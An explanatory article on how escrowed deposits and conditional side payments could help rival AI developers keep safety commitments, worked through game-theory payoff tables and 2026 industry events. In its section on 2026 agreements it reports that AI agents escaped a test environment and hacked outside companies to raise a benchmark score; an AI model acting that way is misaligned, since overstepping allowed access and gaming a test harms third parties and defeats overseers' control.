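# Escrowed deposits and conditional side payments between AI developers

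## What problem would deposits between AI developers solve?

Escrowed deposits and conditional side payments are financial devices that could help competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep a shared safety commitment. Under a deposit scheme, each company gives money to a neutral party and gets it back only if it keeps the commitment. Under a side-payment scheme, companies promise to pay each other only if the recipient acts safely. Both devices come from economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The case for using them between AI developers is mostly argument from that theory and from analogies with other industries, rather than observation.

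The underlying problem is competition over speed. Testing a model thoroughly, securing it against theft or delaying its release takes time, which rivals can use to get ahead. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, described how this can lead to a race to the bottom. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind and cut theirs too. They all end up with about the same ranking as before, but with riskier systems. The researchers called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

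### The choice between safe and fast

Suppose two developers have agreed to finish certain tests before training a larger model. Each then decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep the agreement (safe) or break it to gain speed (fast). The base table gives each developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, using illustrative figures.

| | Firm B safe | Firm B fast |
|---|---|---|
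| **Firm A safe** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A fast** | A earns 10, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Each firm earns T = 10 if it alone is fast, R = 6 if both are safe, P = 3 if both are fast, and S = 1 if it alone is safe.

When both firms are safe, they share the market, run a low risk of a costly accident, and earn 6 billion dollars each. If Firm A goes fast while Firm B stays safe, A releases its product first, wins most of the customers and earns 10 billion. The difference between T and R, here 4 billion, is the temptation gain. B has paid for its tests and lost the market, so it earns 1 billion. B would do better by going fast too, but then neither firm has a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident, so each earns 3 billion. Neither firm will return to safe on its own, because its profit would drop from 3 billion to 1 billion if its rival stayed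 fast.

If B is safe, Firm A earns 10 by being fast and 6 by being safe. If B is fast, A earns 3 by being fast and 1 by being safe. Fast is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever B does, and in the base table it is B's too. Both firms being fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet both would earn twice as much if both were safe. A game with this structure, in which T > R > P > S, is a prisoner's dilemma.

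The table may not fit real AI developers well. Askell and colleagues assumed that whoever comes first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they conceded that late entrants often do better because they can build on the leader's research without paying for it. If the first-mover advantage is weak, T shrinks and the dilemma may disappear. They also assumed that companies care only about profit, which they did not believe but adopted as a worst case. Real firms also choose among degrees of caution. A company may neglect safety without deciding to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word.

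Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives another reason to doubt the numbers. Safety can win recruits and customers, which would raise the safe firm's payoff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". The evidence is his account of his own company's recruiting, and he also grants that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is very real.

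A dilemma also requires that both firms see racing as dangerous. A developer that sees little danger in it may value P at least as highly as R. It then loses nothing when everyone races, so it has no reason to put money into an arrangement that slows everyone down.

### Why a promise is not enough

A mutual promise to be safe would not change the payoffs in the table if breaking it carried no penalty. Firm A would still earn 10 instead of 6 by going fast if its rival kept the promise, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival broke it. Each firm can work this out about the other, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise.

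In 2018 OpenAI made roughly this sort of promise, which Askell and colleagues cite. The company said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with the right values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The pledge puts no money at risk, so a rival has to judge it by OpenAI's reputation. A firm that breaks a public promise may lose staff, customers or the goodwill of regulators. But that loss changes the firm's choice only if it outweighs the profit from moving faster, and nobody can say in advance how large the loss will be.

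Greater trust does not repair the base table either. Let p be the probability that firm A assigns to B being safe. Following the method of Askell and colleagues, A compares the expected value of its two choices:

- Safe: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p
- Fast: 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p

Going fast is worth 2 + 2p more to A than being safe, a positive amount for every value of p. If A thinks B is equally likely to be safe or go fast, being safe is worth 3.5 billion dollars and going fast 6.5 billion. In this table, the more confident A is that B will be safe, the more A gains from cheating by going fast, up to 4 billion dollars when A is certain.

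Askell and colleagues identified five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four concern the payoffs: mutual safety is worth more (higher R, or shared upside), a firm that is safe alone suffers less (higher S, or low exposure), a firm that is fast alone gains less (lower T, or low advantage), and a general race is worse for everyone (lower P, or shared downside). Changing a payoff can also make trust useful. If T fell from 10 to 5 and nothing else changed, being fast would be worth 3 + 2p to firm A, and it would do better by being safe whenever it put the chance of B being safe above two thirds.

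Developers can use deposits and side payments to change their payoffs. Askell and colleagues wrote that a company might commit itself to acting in a certain way by deliberately creating an incentive to do so, though they left the design open. They also wrote that companies should be willing to spend money on cooperative arrangements to the extent that this helps them capture the value of cooperation, which gives a selfish firm a reason to want such a mechanism. In the base table, each firm earns 3 billion dollars more when both are safe than when both are fast, so that is the most either would pay to move from both being fast to both being safe.

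### Deposits, escrow and side payments

A deposit is money or another asset that someone hands over in advance and loses if they break a commitment. For example, a tenant gives the landlord a month's rent and forfeits it if they wreck the flat. The weakness of this arrangement is that the landlord holds the money and also profits by keeping it.

Escrow deals with this by having a third party hold the asset and release it only on stated conditions. A house buyer, for example, may pay the price to an escrow agent, who passes it to the seller only once the buyer owns the house. In a scheme between AI developers, the neutral party that holds the deposits is called the custodian, and it could be a bank. The bank would take a deposit from each of two developers and return each one when an agreed assessor confirmed that the firm had finished its tests. Otherwise, it would apply a forfeiture rule,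 fixed in advance, that sets when a firm loses its deposit and who receives it.

A conditional side payment is money that one party promises to pay another only if the other acts as specified. For example, a city might promise to pay upstream farmers for each year they keep fertiliser out of the river. Similarly, one AI developer might promise a second a billion dollars only if the second delays a training run until its tests are complete.

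People backed promises with something they could lose long before the theory existed. Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court as a guarantee of a treaty. The economist Thomas Schelling drew on this practice in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which he argued that the power to bind oneself is an advantage in bargaining. He pointed out that the law gives companies the right to be sued, which is useful to them because nobody would lend to, or contract with, a company that could not be held to its word.

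Oliver Williamson, also an economist, applied the idea to business in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*. In his central case, a supplier can serve a buyer cheaply only by building a specialised plant that would be worth little to anyone else. The supplier would bear the loss if the buyer later cancelled its orders, so it hesitates to build or charges more. The buyer can reassure the supplier by posting a "hostage", meaning any asset the buyer forfeits if it cancels, and gets a better price in return. Williamson also warned that whoever receives the hostage may be tempted to find a pretext for keeping it. The best hostage is therefore something the giver values highly but the holder has little use for. Cash is worth the same to everybody, which is one reason to place it with a neutral custodian instead of the rival.

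Each AI developer fears that the other will go fast, so both would have to post a deposit.

### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down development in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

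On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. The signers asked for the means to slow down if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but the statement did not commit any employer to slowing down.

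In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the base table, this is a move from P to R. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress; and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. He wrote that some of the coordination in the second step is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Antitrust law would pose the same difficulty for deposits.

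Dario Amodei's rivals replied briefly and warmly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a post in which Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said of the outside evaluators that "we will do the same". Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman's promise on evaluators was the only specific commitment in these replies. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would agree that everyone should slow down whether or not it meant to slow down itself.

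On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these four commitments at length. None of them limits how fast a company may train or release models or sets a penalty for a breach. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord is voluntary and provides for no common government-appointed auditor. Two companies could therefore each pass their own audit against different standards.

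Other industries give some reason to think that the missing penalty matters. Askell and colleagues compared two American programmes of self-regulation, Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful, and Askell and colleagues suggested that this may be because a government regulator backs it and can impose meaningful sanctions. A comparison of two programmes in very different industries is not conclusive, but it fits the theory.

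By November Amodei was asking for legislation, and his second essay sets out five principles for a law on advanced AI, including a speed limit on using AI to build its own successors. A law with penalties would change the payoffs of every firm under it at once. But laws take time, and his September essay had urged companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Until a law passes, companies could use deposits to impose penalties on themselves by contract.

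Anthropic also slowed down by itself, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). For those weeks, the company is taking precautions without any assurance that its rivals will do the same. Google had released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, although a release schedule doesn't show whether a company has skimped on tests. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Such narrow leads make the dilemma worse, according to the analysis by Askell and colleagues, because a firm just ahead of or close behind its rival has more to gain by going fast while the other waits.

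## How does a forfeitable deposit change a firm's choice?

A deposit makes going fast more expensive and leaves the profit from being safe unchanged. Suppose firms A and B have each given the custodian D billion dollars. Each firm chooses once between safe and fast, and the custodian always knows which firms kept the agreement. It returns a safe firm's money and withholds a fast firm's. This simple case shows how large the deposits must be, although real inspectors make mistakes and real races go on for years. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, by Keren and Raub, discusses the same idea as a general remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, under the names "hostage posting" and "pledging of a bond".

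### How large the deposit must be

A fast firm now earns D less than before, so T becomes T − D and P becomes P − D. R and S do not change, because a safe firm gets its money back. If B is safe, A earns R by being safe and T − D by being fast. If B is fast, A earns S by being safe and P − D by being fast. Safe is therefore A's dominant strategy only when two conditions hold:

- D > T − R
- D > P − S

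In the base table T − R is 4 and P − S is 2, so each firm must deposit more than 4 billion dollars. The next table gives firm A's profit in billions of dollars for deposits of different sizes. B's profits mirror A's.

| Deposit | Both safe | A fast, B safe | A safe, B fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | −2 |

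A deposit of 1 billion dollars doesn't change either firm's choice. A still earns more by going fast, whether B is safe (9 against 6) or fast (2 against 1), so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms go fast and forfeit their deposits, and each ends up with 2 billion dollars instead of the 3 billion it would have earned without the scheme.

With 3 billion dollars at stake, each firm wants to do the opposite of the other. A would go fast against a safe rival, earning 7 instead of 6, but stay safe against a fast one, earning 1 instead of 0. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models built on games of this kind, uses Chicken to represent brinkmanship. The game has two equilibria in which one firm is fast and the other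 safe, but the payoffs don't determine which firm gets the higher payoff by going fast. The firms may also choose at random. If each goes fast half the time, neither can gain by changing its odds, and both go fast in one case out of four.

A deposit of 5 billion dollars meets both conditions. If B is safe, A earns 6 billion by being safe and 5 billion by being fast. If B is fast, A earns 1 billion by being safe and loses 2 billion by being fast. The same holds for B, so both are safe and each earns 6 billion.

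The temptation gain can also be smaller than P − S. If T were 7 instead of 10, the temptation gain would be 1 billion dollars, while P − S would still be 2 billion. With a deposit of 1.5 billion, A would earn 5.5 by going fast against a safe rival, less than the 6 it earns by being safe. Against a fast rival, it would earn 1.5 by going fast and only 1 by being safe. There are now two equilibria, one where both firms are safe and one where both are fast. Each firm would be safe if it thought its rival more likely than not to be safe. With this deposit, a firm no longer gains by going fast against a safe rival, but it may still go fast because it fears its rival will. Only a deposit above 2 billion removes that reason too.

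Deng (2014), in *The security deposit for finitely repeated Prisoner's dilemma*, proposed a larger sum for a game with a fixed number of rounds. There, each player who has agreed to cooperate throughout deposits T − S, the whole distance between the best and worst results of a round. In the base table that would be 9 billion dollars. It is enough to prevent cheating, but more than a single round requires, and Deng acknowledged that the calculation might not be the best one. (*Refundable Deposits*, a paper on the same kind of game, spreads the payments over the rounds instead of collecting everything at the start: *Refundable Deposits* (2026).)

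In Deng's numerical example, both players earn 8 when they cooperate, but one would earn 10 by cheating and the other 24. Deng's formula requires a deposit of 6 from the first and 20 from the second, while the one-round condition requires just over 2 and just over 16. A developer that could take most of the market by cheating therefore has to post a larger deposit than one that could take little.

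### What happens to a forfeited deposit

Under the rule so far, a firm that goes fast loses its deposit whatever its rival does. The firms could instead agree that a firm loses its deposit only if it goes fast while its rival stays safe, or that the deposit goes to the rival that stayed safe. The table shows firm A's profit under each rule with a deposit of 5 billion dollars. In the last column, the custodian returns both deposits if both firms go fast, because neither has earned the other's by staying safe.

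| | No deposit | Lost whatever the rival did | Lost only if the rival was safe | Paid to a rival that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A fast, B safe | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A safe, B fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Both fast | 3 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

Staying safe is the better reply to a fast rival because a firm that speeds up forfeits 5 billion dollars whatever the rival did. This rule can look harsh, since it penalizes even a firm that speeds up only because its rival has already done so.

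Returning a firm's deposit when its rival also went fast weakens the scheme considerably, though it seems fairer and resembles the familiar idea that one party's breach releases the other. If A expects B to go fast, A earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being safe, as it did without a deposit. Both firms going fast is therefore still an equilibrium, however large the deposit. If each is convinced the other will cheat, both will cheat and get their deposits back. A larger deposit does make A willing to be safe when it is less sure that B will be. With a deposit of 5 billion, A prefers to be safe if it puts the chance of B being safe above two thirds, and with 10 billion, above one quarter.

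Paying the money to the safe rival solves this problem by raising S instead of lowering P. If B goes fast while A is safe, A receives B's 5 billion dollars on top of its own 1 billion, for a total of 6 billion, the same as if B had been safe too. Since A earns 6 billion by being safe whatever B does, it no longer has to guess B's choice. The deposit must again exceed both T − R and P − S, and in the base table a deposit of R − S, or 5 billion, fully covers the loss from being exploited. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009), a survey of research on such pledges, starts with a model in which the pledge binds the party that posts it, then adds compensation as a further effect.

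Compensation also gives each firm a reason to accuse the other. If both are safe but A persuades the custodian that B cheated, A ends up with 11 billion dollars. Williamson worried that the holder of a hostage would look for a pretext to keep it, and here the rival has a similar incentive. This incentive does no harm while the custodian knows the truth, but it could do considerable harm when the evidence is unclear. Giving the forfeited money to a charity or a research fund would avoid the problem but leave the safe firm uncompensated.

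When the deposit is large enough and the custodian makes no mistakes, neither firm forfeits anything. Both see that they would earn less by going fast and losing the deposit, so they stay safe and get their money back. Apart from fees and whatever the money could have earned elsewhere, a deposit of 50 billion dollars would then cost an honest firm no more than one of 5 billion. A deposit that is too small costs firms more, because they go fast anyway and forfeit it. The custodian must still be ready to act on a breach, but it already holds the money, so a firm could not escape the penalty by refusing to pay.

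### When the race is not a prisoner's dilemma

These results assume that T is a firm's best outcome and that both firms prefer mutual safety to a general race. If either assumption is false, the deposit has a different effect.

In a stag hunt, R is larger than T. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together, so each prefers to hunt the stag only if the others will too. The base table becomes a stag hunt if T falls from 10 to 5, perhaps because customers shun a firm that skips its tests. Neither firm then wants to go fast if its rival is safe, but each may still do so for fear that its rival will go fast, unless it believes the chance of its rival being safe is above two thirds.

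Here the deposit provides reassurance. If each firm posts 1 billion dollars, the confidence a firm needs that the other will choose safe, before doing so itself, falls from two thirds to one third. Above 2 billion, half the sum required in the original base table, it needs no such confidence because safe is dominant. Agreeing to post a deposit can also reassure the other firm, since a firm that planned to go fast would forfeit its money.

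In a deadlock, P is larger than R, so both firms would rather race than both be safe. Developers that see little danger in racing are in this position. If P rises from 3 to 7, a deposit above 6 billion dollars would make safe the dominant choice, but would cost each firm 1 billion in lost profit. With a smaller deposit, the firms might still race and forfeit it. They would therefore gain nothing from a voluntary scheme, though a government could still force them to slow down if racing harmed other people.

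### Which game are AI developers playing?

Much of the public debate assumes a prisoner's dilemma. The employees' statement of July 2026 says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each ends up sabotaging the other. *GT-HarmBench* classifies races over AI capabilities as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. An agreement to finish safety tests before training a larger model involves both a capabilities race and the adoption of a safe practice.

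*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that this assumption fails once the danger is high enough. The post answers a claim by Hunter Ash, a social media commentator, that fear of disaster could hold developers back only if the probability of disaster were "well north of 50%". In the post's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. If neither builds, both get zero. If one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. In either case, the winner loses control of its AI with probability h, and then both sides lose K.

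A side that builds alone can therefore expect (1 − h)W − hK. If this is above zero, that side wants to build even when its rival holds back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below zero, the game is a stag hunt. The crossover is at h = W/(W + K). If losing control is as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 50 per cent, and Ash's figure would be right. It falls to 10 per cent if losing control is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. It concludes that, strictly speaking, an agreement not to build would need no enforcement once each side was sure of the other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance.

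Katzke and Futerman (2025) similarly call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Grace (2026) also argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good, even from a selfish point of view.

The post also notes that a deadlock appears at very low risk if losing the race is less bad than winning is good. The table below uses the post's model with illustrative payoffs of 100 for winning, −60 for losing, and −900 for loss of control. The last column applies the one-round condition to these payoffs.

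| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game | Deposit that makes safe dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 0 | 11 | −68 | Deadlock | Over 90, which both sides refuse |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | −26 | −102 | Prisoner's dilemma | Over 76 |
| 20% | −100 | 0 | −164 | −228 | Stag hunt | Over 64 |

The same two rivals can thus be in any of the three games, depending on how dangerous they think the technology is. The argument depends heavily on the value of K. A company can lose no more than everything it has, so counting only profit, K may not be many times W. The larger ratios of K to W make sense if executives also count their own lives and other people's. One commenter on the post noted that personal motives can also favour speed, since someone might hope that superintelligence will arrive in time to save them from dying of old age.

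The strongest reply is that fear of a shared disaster does not restrain a firm whose rival is already racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) makes this reply to an earlier version of the stag-hunt argument by three researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing whether to accelerate. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B, and both lose c if either has accelerated. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. Accelerating alone therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected prize. If that exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less than c, both countries holding back is also an equilibrium.

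Tan objects that this describes a choice made before the race begins. Once a rival is accelerating, a country that waits will either lose to the rival's successful AI or suffer the disaster along with everyone else. The disaster would harm the country whether it waited or raced, so that harm cancels out when the country compares the two options. Tan even finds that a larger disaster widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which competitors deploy their AI although they expect this to leave them worse off.

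The two arguments are partly about different gaps. In the RAND model, the shared cost c lowers T − R because a country that accelerates alone creates the danger, but it doesn't affect P − S because the danger already exists when a rival accelerates. Similarly, in the table above, raising the risk from 5 to 20 per cent removes the temptation to cheat but lowers the deposit that makes safe dominant only from 76 to 64. Greater danger can therefore make an agreement stable among firms that trust each other, but it does little for firms that don't. A deposit can help those firms because only a firm that goes fast loses it, so it also lowers P − S. Tan's remedies include a private liability with this property, but it would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one player, and no company could post that much against a global catastrophe. The one-round condition requires a smaller deposit,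 which has to outweigh only the gain from going fast.

Tan's result depends on a race in which the loser gets almost nothing and cannot reduce the danger by waiting. Both assumptions are doubtful for companies. Askell and colleagues noted that late entrants often do well, and a leading firm that slows down may make everyone safer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this second possibility with two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other's changes. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk grows as that firm gets further ahead of the threshold. The leader can therefore lower the risk by pausing.

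Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. When risk is low, two firms tied at the threshold both do better by racing than by keeping pace with safety, so the game is a deadlock. In the middle range, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In one of their examples from this range, a leader earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing if its rival will never slow down, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down. When risk is high, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

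A prisoner's dilemma can return in this model when the firms cannot see each other's unreleased systems. In the middle range, a long enough delay between building a system and releasing it lets a firm build up a lead before its rival can respond. Both firms would still prefer a slower pace, but neither can count on the other to keep to it. AI companies do have unreleased systems, so this version may be closer to their situation than the one with full visibility.

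There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. In any single round, two unsafe players earned more than two safe ones, a deadlock, but unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. In an analysis not planned in advance, people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. The participants were not running companies, and the risk was private instead of shared. Still, the results give some support to the idea that reassurance about a rival matters more than a stronger warning about the danger.

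Company leaders' statements suggest that they now see the game differently. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei said that slowing down had not made much sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, but that the situation is now "totally different". His statement does not fit a deadlock, but it commits him to nothing. Offering firms a mutual deposit would be a better test, because firms in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt stand to gain from it and firms in a deadlock do not. A refusal would still be hard to interpret, since a company that wants a slowdown might refuse because it distrusts the custodian.

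## What can payments between rivals do that deposits cannot?

When a deposit scheme works, each firm gets back only its own money. This suits two equal firms, but a firm that would earn more from racing than from mutual safety has no reason to join. A payment from its rival might give it one. Payments can also come from outside the race, for example from a government. However, a firm may use payments to buy an advantage over its rival.

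### How the compensation mechanism works

Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, proposed the compensation mechanism for situations in which one party's choices help or harm another. The parties first offer payments that depend on what the other does, then see the offers and choose how to act. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, applied the mechanism to two players who can each offer to pay the other to cooperate. Their laboratory test gave it encouraging but qualified support.

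Suppose firm A promises firm B x billion dollars if B is safe, and B promises A the same. A owes the money whenever B is safe, even if A goes fast. The table adds these payments to the base table and shows A's profit in billions of dollars.

| Each firm's offer | Both safe | A fast, B safe | A safe, B fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

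When both firms are safe, the two payments cancel and each keeps its 6 billion, and when both are fast, neither owes anything. Offers of 3 billion make the game Chicken, as deposits of that size did, and offers above 4 billion make safe the dominant strategy for both. A's own promise has no effect on A's choice, because whether A owes that money depends on B's conduct. For safe to be dominant for A, B's promise must exceed both T − R and P − S, the same two gaps that a deposit must cover. The last row is identical to the result of a 5 billion dollar deposit that goes to a rival that stayed safe.

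The firms also have to choose how much to offer. *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* (Qin, 2005) identifies which offers can lead two self-interested players to cooperate. In the base table, the only such offer is exactly 4 billion dollars from each firm. If A offered more, it could reduce its offer and B would still choose safe. If A offered less, B could choose fast, and A would then do best to stay safe and collect B's 4 billion, for a total of 5 billion instead of 6. At exactly 4 billion, each firm earns the same from either choice, and the result assumes that it chooses safe. A real contract would therefore set the sum slightly higher.

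A bare promise to pay is no more credible than one to be safe. Once B has finished its tests, A already has the benefit and would rather keep the money. If B expects this, the offer won't affect its choice. Qin suggests that each player place the promised sum in escrow, and notes that escrow and performance bonds are normal in property and construction. Two AI developers would therefore each have to lock up about 4 billion dollars, as much as under the deposit scheme, and the custodian would need the same evidence about which firm had been safe.

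Payments have an advantage over deposits if each firm can decide how much to put in. Suppose A deposits 5 billion dollars, which B will receive if A goes fast, whatever B does. B deposits nothing, so it still has every reason to go fast. A's best reply is to stay safe and earn 1 billion, because by going fast it would forfeit its deposit and lose 2 billion. B earns 10 billion. The deposit restrains only A, so neither firm would want to be the one that deposits. By Qin's conditions, self-chosen deposits of this kind cannot produce mutual safety in the base table. The compensation mechanism avoids this problem because a firm that offers too little gives its rival a reason to go fast. A deposit scheme can avoid it too if the custodian returns every deposit unless both firms have paid in the agreed amount.

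### Payments between unequal firms

Real developers differ in how far ahead they are and in how much they would gain from a slowdown. Suppose mutual safety still earns the two firms 12 billion dollars in total, but A gets the larger share because it is ahead and the agreement preserves its lead. The other payoffs stay the same. Each firm must then offer its rival enough to match the 10 billion that the rival could earn by going fast alone.

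| Profits if both are safe (A, B) | A offers B | B offers A | Profits after payments (A, B) | Does the mechanism work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 4 | 4 | 6, 6 | Yes |
| 7, 5 | 5 | 3 | 5, 7 | Yes |
| 8.5, 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.5, 8.5 | No, A would pay B just over 2 and go fast |
| 9.5, 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.5, 9.5 | No, A would rather race |

The payments no longer cancel out. In this example they swap the two firms' profits, because both could earn the same 10 billion by cheating and the firm that gains less from mutual safety needs the larger inducement. The mechanism pays most to whichever firm is most tempted to cheat, so firms have a reason to exaggerate their temptation. The parties must therefore be well informed about each other's payoffs, a condition Varian includes in his title, but AI developers know little about what a rival's unreleased model would earn.

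The mechanism fails for the 8.5 to 3.5 split, even though that split is still a prisoner's dilemma. B has no reason to offer A more than the 1.5 billion needed to get A to choose safe. A can then cut its own offer from 6.5 billion to just over 2 billion and go fast. B will still choose safe, since this leaves it slightly more than the 3 billion it would earn by going fast, and A keeps almost 8 billion. The mechanism is also efficient only for certain prisoner's dilemma payoffs (Charness, Frechette and Qin, 2005).

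Qin gives the exact conditions under which rewards can produce mutual safety. First, the temptation gain must be at least P − S for both firms, or at most P − S for both. Second, neither firm's temptation gain may exceed the other's R − S, or the other would rather put up with the cheating than pay to prevent it. With the 8.5 to 3.5 split, P − S is 2 billion for both firms. The first condition fails because A's temptation gain is 1.5 billion and B's is 6.5 billion.

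Deposits alone can't make the 9.5 to 2.5 split work either, because B earns 3 billion by racing and only 2.5 billion under mutual safety. But deposits combined with a payment can. Suppose A promises B 2 billion dollars for being safe, and both firms post deposits. If both are safe, A earns 7.5 billion and B earns 4.5 billion, so both do better than by racing. B must deposit more than 5.5 billion to remove its incentive to cheat, while A needs to deposit just over 2 billion. Because B's deposit deters it from cheating, the payment only has to make joining worthwhile for B, and A pays far less than the 7.5 billion it would have to offer without deposits.

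Any payment between 0.5 and 6.5 billion dollars would leave both firms better off than racing. The theory doesn't determine where in that range they would settle, and they might fail to agree. The laggard could also be the one paying, because a leader that expects to win the race may want compensation for slowing down, but the laggard may be short of cash.

### When a payment buys an advantage

The compensation mechanism lets a firm promise only a fixed sum, paid if its rival is safe. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, asked what happens when players can make any binding offer, including payments that depend on what both of them do. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when the players know everything relevant and contracts cost nothing. This is surprising because the economist Ronald Coase had argued that people who can bargain freely and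 without cost will reach an efficient arrangement.

The base table shows how this can happen. Suppose B has promised A 4 billion dollars for being safe. A replaces its own matching offer with two promises:

- If A is safe, it will refund B's 4 billion.
- If A is fast and B is safe, A will pay B 2.1 billion.

The refund cancels B's inducement, so A once again earns more by going fast whatever B does. B can see this, and it stays safe because that earns it 1 billion dollars plus A's 2.1 billion, while going fast too would earn it 3 billion. A ends up with 7.9 billion, compared with 6 billion if both had stayed safe, and B gets 3.1 billion. A has in effect paid B to stay safe while A itself goes fast, and the danger to the public from A's untested model remains.

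Jackson and Wilkie's condition depends on a player's "solo payoff", the most that player could secure if it alone could make promises. With two players, an outcome can last only if each receives at least its solo payoff. Otherwise one will cancel the other's promises, as A did, and make its own. In the base table, each firm's solo payoff is T − (P − S), or 8 billion dollars. Together they would need 16 billion, but the best outcome yields only 12 billion. Mutual safety and a general race are therefore both unstable under unrestricted promises.

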